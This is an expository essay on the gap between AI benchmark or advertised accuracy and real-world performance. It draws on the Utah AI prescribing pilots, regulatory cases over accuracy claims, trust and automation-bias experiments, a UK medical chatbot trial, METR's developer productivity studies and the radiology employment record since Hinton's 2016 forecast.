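After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments commissioned a large group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write a scientific report on advanced AI. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), includes a familiar chart on which AI passes human performance on ImageNet, Switchboard and SQuAD. The text describes this as reaching or exceeding "average human-level performance" on some benchmarks.

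About ten pages later, Bengio and his colleagues warn that measures of human performance are often unreliable. They note that the ImageNet baseline came from a single graduate student, so it was not an average. They also distinguish people's performance on a test from their competence at a task, which includes coping with unusual cases. In 2016 the White House had accepted the measurement but warned against reading too much into it. By 2024, people writing official reports were also questioning the measurement itself.

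Two full editions later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) included the heading "Benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance". They still report that AI performs at or above the level of human experts, but specify that this is on standardised evaluations. One study they cite found that models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than more reliable models, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, despite similar benchmark scores. Another examined more than 300,000 real medical conversations and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores.

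Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could diagnose more accurately than physicians in some simulations but was not yet reliable enough for real clinics. They were describing general-purpose systems across many kinds of cases, and stronger models have appeared since. When they wrote, one US state had already let an AI system take part in prescribing.

### Three questions for policymakers

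Salaudeen and colleagues wrote their 2025 guide for officials who have to judge such claims. It has three questions, about the claim, the test and whether they match. To answer the first, an official has to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, which can't, such as intelligence. A high score on an arithmetic test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

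Graduate-level reasoning, which companies have claimed based on GPQA scores, is also a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues believe that such interpretations of benchmarks already influence decisions about regulation, funding and deployment. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because officials seldom record how much weight they gave a particular number.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Executives and officials have cited detection rates to lawmakers in debates about online content, including in Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress, discussion of the UK Home Office's tool for finding extremist videos, and the EU debate on scanning private messages. Utah's decision is an unusually useful case because the state later published results from the system it approved.

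In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the program as the first state-approved one in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

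Politico reported at the time that Doctronic had given data on 500 urgent-care cases to the state, and that the AI's treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2% of them (all but four). *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a 2025 paper from the company, gives the same figure but reports that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the physician's in 81% of cases. Different diagnoses can lead to the same advice, so agreement on treatment was the easier standard to meet.

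The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the system could take over routine prescription renewals while keeping the safety and quality that patients expect. But Doctronic had tested treatment plans for urgent-care patients, and a system could be good at those and poor at renewals. Someone with a sore throat needs a decision about a new complaint, whereas someone who has taken a blood-pressure drug for a year needs a check that it still works and is still safe.

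It is unclear how much the 99.2% figure influenced Utah. Healthesystems reports that the state required physicians to check the AI's work, which suggests that officials did not accept the figure as proof. In October, Utah approved a second pilot with a similar design, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

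| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | Monthly review | Weekly sample |

Nolla's AI makes the harder decision, because no physician has prescribed the drug before. But it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do less harm than a wrong heart drug would.

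Staged review gives the state evidence from real patients on the task it has approved, which the urgent-care figure could not. If physicians find no serious errors in n independent cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Finding none in Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and finding none in Doctronic's first 250 with a rate of up to 1.2%. These stages can reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones.

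### Doctronic's first five months

In May the state released Doctronic's first results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that physicians objected to.

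If Utah had expected 99.2% agreement on renewals, its estimate would have been about eight percentage points too high. The urgent-care figure was a poor guide to renewals, but the drop does not mean that the system got worse, because the two figures measure different tasks.

The 91% is also difficult to interpret alone. If physicians would have approved 91% of all requests, a program that approved every request would have scored just as well. A system can raise its agreement rate by passing more of the difficult cases to people, which may be sensible but saves physicians less work. Because physicians disagree with one another, the rate at which two of them agree would be a useful human baseline.

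The sample was small. The pilot was still in its first phase, which covers 250 patients, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the AI prescribing pilot. The AI policy office replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. This reply addresses concerns about the first phase but not the second, when the AI's renewals can reach a pharmacy before a physician has seen them. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

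Part of the dispute is about which human baseline to use. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record from an in-person provider. They compared the advantages of having the record with the information US prescribers routinely have when they renew a drug. Microsoft and IBM had faced the same choice of baseline, between routine and careful transcription. Ordinary practice may be the fairer comparison for a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine, but it may be too low a standard for a licensing board that wants to improve prescribing.

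### When authorities ask for proof

Two US enforcement cases were based on advertised accuracy figures. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, accused Workado of making an unsupported claim that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is little better than guessing if half the texts are AI-written.

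According to the FTC, the developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to work well only on academic writing, while Workado sold the product for wider use. This mismatch, known as distribution shift, can harm people who never see the test. For example, a teacher or editor who trusted the 98% accuracy figure might accuse an honest writer of cheating.

Under US advertising law, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC did not have to establish the product's true accuracy for every kind of text. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and notify customers.

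Texas had taken a similar approach to a medical product in September 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement that AI makes up.) At least four large Texas hospitals were using its products. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

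A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate because, by the same 3/n rule, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on what counts as severe, since excluding invented allergies, for example, could lower the rate without any change to the software.

The settlement addressed this problem by requiring Pieces, if it advertises accuracy measures, to explain what they mean and how it calculates them. It imposed no fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and defended its figures. Unlike the FTC, Texas did not publish a competing accuracy figure, so the settlement is weak evidence of how often the software was wrong.

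## Experiments on what people infer from a stated accuracy

To find out what people infer from an accuracy figure, researchers have to give similar people different figures and compare what they do next. Several teams have done this, mostly with members of the public and with little at stake. Other experiments measured how well doctors, patients and programmers worked with software, without varying a stated figure. Their results matter to anyone who uses a system's own score to predict how well people will do with it.

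### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and guessed whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess.

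In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues split 1,994 participants into five groups. Four groups each heard a different figure for how often the model had been right in a large set of earlier cases (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%), and the fifth heard no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so only the figure could explain a difference between the groups. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and used 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions.

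They measured trust mainly by what people did:

- agreement fraction = cases where the final guess matched the model / all cases
- switch fraction = cases where a person changed a guess to match the model / cases where the first guess differed from the model's

The switch fraction is more informative than simple agreement, since people often agree with a model by coincidence. Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more than those who were told 60% or 70% or given no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction.

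Halfway through, all the participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 80% on the first 20 dates. After that, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, though its effect was still statistically significant. People who had been told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more, on average, after seeing that it had scored 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on their own. Yin and colleagues think that people mostly compared the model's score with their own rather than with its advertised accuracy.

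Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| | | 100% | Still present |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Still present at every level |

The last two experiments seem to disagree about what happens when people see an accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that in this case a 30-point difference between the stated figures was too small to have a detectable effect, while a 40-point difference was large enough.

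A headline figure therefore seems to matter most to people who have not yet used the system, such as someone reading a press release or deciding whether to buy. Using the system provides only a rough check on the figure. A score based on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so a person can reject a good model because it happened to get the first few predictions wrong.

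### The size of the effect

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. Some participants heard that the model's accuracy was 60% and others heard 90%. In half of the groups, the model was actually right on only 55% of the first 20 dates. In those groups, before any feedback, the higher figure had these effects:

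- People's estimate of the chance that a prediction was correct rose by 2.7 percentage points.
- The agreement fraction rose by 2.9 points.
- The switch fraction rose by 5.5 points.

These changes are small for a 30-point difference in stated accuracy. Participants seem to have treated the figure as weak evidence, which is reasonable for a claim they could not check.

High confidence scores, by contrast, raised people's estimate that a prediction was correct by 7.2 points but had no reliable effect on whether people followed it. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a good confidence score can help users identify which predictions to reject. But predictions with higher confidence were clearly more likely to be correct for only one of the four models, so participants lost little by disregarding the scores.

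The wording of an accuracy figure can matter as much as its size. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a model's help to judge whether texts were deceptive. They trusted the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than chance when two answers are equally common. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency (along the lines of "right in 5 cases out of 10"), the extra trust almost disappeared.

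It is unclear whether stating a low accuracy usually raises trust. Yin and colleagues found no clear difference in trust between people told that a model was 60% or 70% accurate and people given no accuracy figure. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust either.

### Learning without feedback

Outside an experiment, users don't get a scorecard after 20 cases. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an assistant's accuracy with and without one. They warned participants that the assistant might be wrong but did not state its accuracy.

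In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Every student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the chatbot argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

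Across four experiments, people who got feedback accepted a helpful assistant's advice 67% of the time and an unhelpful assistant's advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to trust.

This was a harsh test, since ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend wrong answers and the conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know and may wait years to learn whether financial or career advice was good. Until then, a published accuracy figure may be the best evidence they have, even if it comes from a different task.

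### From a few answers to unseen tasks

People also judge a system by asking it a few questions, then decide from the answers what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person sees how it answered another.

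This step can make accuracy in use very different from accuracy on a benchmark:

benchmark accuracy = Σ p(x) × t(x)

accuracy in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weight p(x) is the question's share of the benchmark, and h(x) is its share of the questions people give the model. A benchmark uses the same p(x) for every model, but h(x) depends on what people believe about the particular model, so a model with a higher benchmark score can be less accurate in use.

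Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Both can do all arithmetic, and the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets right answers every time. The same user sees the stronger model solve a hard calculus problem and asks it all kinds of mathematics questions. If a third of the questions are single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

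Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize in an online survey, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents kept their original estimate. A program trained on the responses predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

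Vafa and colleagues then used this program in place of people to assess eight language models. They scored each combination of belief and answer as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

In this formula, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the user's believed chance that the answer is correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. With α = 1, a user would rely on the model whenever b is above 50%. With α = 99, the user would rely on it only once b reached 99%, as one might with medical advice.

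With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569), and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 versus 0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because a few impressive answers lead people to expect success where the model fails.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the survey. The gap of 0.013 is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and no real user relied on GPT-4. Respondents saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, and they weren't told the models' names, so a headline figure could not influence them. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Those of 2026 would get many more of these questions right, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's research agents, for instance, were far better at monitoring training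 runs than at writing the code that serves models, so a user who tried only the first task would expect too much of the second.

### Specialists and automation bias

An early test with breast-screening specialists suggests that professional training doesn't always protect people from these mistakes. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 specialists read 60 sets of breast X-rays with a computer's prompts marking suspicious areas, and another 19 read the same X-rays without prompts. Those with prompts found fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the computer had failed to mark.

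This is automation bias in response to the absence of a prompt. The test set contained an unusually large share of cancers that the software got wrong, so the result shows what can happen when software fails. Records from hospitals that used such prompts are better evidence of the software's average effect on patients. The two groups also consisted of different specialists, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

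More recent work suggests that people can resist the bias if they have a reason to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI made people far more confident and far less accurate when nothing depended on their answers. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. Yin and colleagues had offered ten cents for each correct prediction and found that the money had no effect. The two experiments used different tasks, so it is hard to say how a much larger stake, such as a patient's life, would change the results.

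### Too little trust in accurate systems

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the predictions. Seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the patient's history did improve their accuracy.

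The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. If the same shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the software to identify pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

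Members of the public underused good advice in two studies from 2026. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they saw the most detail. They would have reached 75% by following the AI every time. An override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. The extra detail made people follow the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

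Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was about 76% accurate on these questions too, they must have rejected many of its correct answers. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the size of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's is uncertain.

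A user who knows that a system is right 76% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular answer is right, and this can lead them both to follow bad advice and to reject good advice.

### Chatbots and medical advice in Britain

A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem and judge the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both steps with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each participant imagined being the patient, named the possible conditions, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

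Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Worse |
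| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time.

The transcripts show that the models' advantage disappeared as users described the scenario and chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct, and users did little better than chance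 at choosing among them.

Some failures came from the models themselves. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

A better benchmark of medical knowledge would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which the participants using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

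The trial ran between August and October 2024, and 2026 models are far more capable. They may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but the trial can't show how much that would help. The participants were also healthy people reading a script. A real patient knows more about their pain than a script contains, but may be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios covered common conditions, which were easier for the control group to search for than a rare disease would be.

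The 94.9% figure was correct for the models alone. A health service that used it to predict patients' accuracy with the models would have overestimated by about 60 percentage points.

### Programmers' expectations and measured speed

Software developers seem well placed to judge how much AI helps them, because they can check much of its work themselves and many use it every day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

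The main measure was the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Even after finishing the study, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Forecasts from economists and machine-learning experts were further off than the developers' own.

A developer does each task only once, either with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Like the students to whom Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, the developers could use the tools for weeks without learning how well the tools worked. They could see the AI produce code quickly, and that is probably easier to remember than the time they spent checking and correcting it.

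The trial had clear limits. It included just sixteen people, who reported their own working times, and only 44% of them had used the main AI tool before. They also knew their large, demanding projects very well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would not help in the same setting.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported different findings in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

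| | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the 2025 trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

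Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than measured. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

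Developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged by how much. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated an average speed-up of 6%, but 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI.

METR has since tried other methods. In one, a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January 2026 and estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without the agent (METR, 2026). The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but they depend on the model's guesses and cover only work that the staff chose to give to the agent.

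METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This shows that a measurement of what AI adds to someone's work can go out of date within one generation of models. Nobody worked without AI, however, so the pilot can't show how far the 19% slowdown of early 2025 has reversed.

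## Forecasts, surveys and employment records

Outside experiments, researchers have to infer people's beliefs about AI from their predictions, their survey answers and the jobs they took or offered. Radiology has the fullest record of this kind. In 2016 a leading computer scientist said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and researchers can now compare his advice with ten years of employment data.

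### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the advice at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. According to the transcript on the website MRI Questions, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. He then said it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

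Hinton was speaking the year after software passed the human score on ImageNet. He gave no accuracy figure in this passage, but such results probably encouraged forecasts like his. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan recalls that the forecasters were writing programs that could tell whether a picture showed a dog or a sailboat. He thinks they understood computer vision but not radiology.

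The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from Hinton's recommendation that training should stop. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients would need. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, discusses the remark and lists five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overriding the software.

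Hinton has since revised the forecast. In an email quoted in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), he wrote that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most image interpretation within a few years. The revision changes more than the timing, because a hospital that planned for such a combination would still have to train radiologists.

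Hinton went further in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans, and he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Hinton still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, but he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he estimates that his timing was off by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year forecast from 2021 to about 2031.

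His warning influenced at least one large hospital. Lohr reports that the heads of radiology at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota responded to it, and to progress in image recognition, by forming a group to assess the technology. They built up an AI team of 40 people, whose tools include one that measures kidney volume and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time. They also kept hiring radiologists, and by 2025 the clinic had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016.

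### Training posts, pay and vacancies

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports a record 1,208 radiology posts in the 2025 match, which assigns medical graduates in the United States to hospitals for specialist training. She describes this as the total for all radiology specialties, but the official results published by AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, show the same number for diagnostic radiology alone. All radiology programmes together offered 1,451 posts, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

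| Diagnostic radiology | Posts offered | Posts filled | Applicants for posts starting in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | not given |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 2,014 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 1,880 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 1,759 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 1,741 |

Hospitals offered about 10% more radiology posts in 2026 than in 2022 and filled nearly all of them, but the number of applicants fell by 14% between 2023 and 2026. Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies these results, thinks AI may have deterred some students. He also points out that only about 67% of applicants got a radiology post in 2023, which gave weaker candidates a good reason to try something else. He expected applications to recover once students noticed that posts had become easier to get. Applications fell by only 1% in 2026, which is consistent with his explanation but doesn't rule out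 fear of AI.

Marit Health reports on its company blog that the share of final-year US medical students applying to radiology had dropped to 3.8% by 2015, the lowest in 25 years. Hinton gave his advice in 2016, so this earlier drop can't have been a response to it.

Pay has risen too. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. That increase implies about $524,000 for 2024, so the two figures probably come from consecutive years and do not conflict.

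Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, while their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that the US government expects the number of jobs to keep growing, by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

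Some reports of a shortage concern radiologic technologists, who perform the scans, rather than radiologists, the doctors who interpret them. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (November 2026) contrasted Hinton's advice about radiologists with a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

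These records show that hospitals want more radiologists than they can find, but not that the software is inaccurate. Only one of the four usual explanations is directly about accuracy, namely that software often does worse in hospitals than on tests. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points on data from hospitals that supplied no training data.

Legal and insurance rules would protect radiologists even if the software outperformed them. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration also sets a higher standard for software that works without a doctor. Mousa gives the example of IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It can be used only for adults not already diagnosed with that damage,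 and it must refer patients to a specialist if their photographs are poor.

Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers fear that a single software fault could harm patients in many hospitals at once. An accuracy figure doesn't measure this risk. If a hundred doctors each miss 5% of tumours, they will seldom all miss the same one, but a hundred copies of a program with the same miss rate will all miss the same tumours.

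A third explanation is that radiologists do much more than interpret images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that interpretation took up 36% of their time. They spent more on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. (Radiologists who read scans remotely all day presumably spend a much larger share on interpretation.) Suppose software took over all of the interpretation, and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans. Then, with both quantities measured relative to today:

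radiologists needed = (1 − 0.36) × number of scans

If the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists, so radiologists' other duties would not protect all their jobs. The number of scans would have to rise by 56% for hospitals to need as many radiologists as before.

The fourth explanation is that increases of that size have happened before. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per insured American patient rose 60%. Cheaper reading was only part of the reason, because scanners also became faster.

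AI has probably not had much effect on demand for radiologists yet. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. Hardly any hospitals have let software read scans alone. The employment data are therefore strong evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but they can't show how well AI reads scans.

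### Surveys of medical students

Several teams have asked medical students whether AI affects their interest in radiology. Their results differ widely, partly because they asked different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, published 2020 | Nearly 500 students | Does AI make you less likely to consider radiology? | Yes for about half |
| Canada, first survey | About 320 students | Would anxiety about AI stop you choosing radiology, if it would otherwise be your first choice? | Yes for one in six |
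| Germany | Students at three medical schools | Will AI replace radiologists? | 82.9% disagreed |
| Thailand | 352 students | Does AI make you less likely to consider radiology? | 28.7% agreed |
| Germany, Switzerland and Austria, January 2024 | 1,184 students | What puts medical students off radiology? | 33% selected AI |
| Canada, reported in 2026 | 401 students and residents | How much did AI influence your choice of specialty? | Extremely for 2.5%, slightly or moderately for 57%, not at all for 35% |

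The results of the UK survey by Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, seem the most alarming, but they may include students who never wanted to be radiologists and could truthfully report being even less likely to become one. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* adds that students who had been taught about AI were more likely to consider radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* used a similar question, and more students disagreed (44%) than agreed (29%).

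The first Canadian survey asked about a more specific group, but its result is easy to misread. AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports that one-sixth of respondents would have ranked radiology first if not for anxiety about AI. According to radRounds, about 320 students responded, and 70 made radiology their first choice. One-sixth of all respondents would be about 53 students. If the fraction refers only to students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, it would be about 14 of 84 (the 70 who chose it plus the 14 deterred), a much smaller loss to the profession.

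The German result measures students' expectations, not their plans. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a Saudi study that reused the Canadian questionnaire, cites the German result alongside the Canadian answers. In Canada, 58.6% of students disagreed that AI would replace radiologists, but 67.7% thought it would reduce the number needed. Asking only about replacement would have missed most of the concern about jobs.

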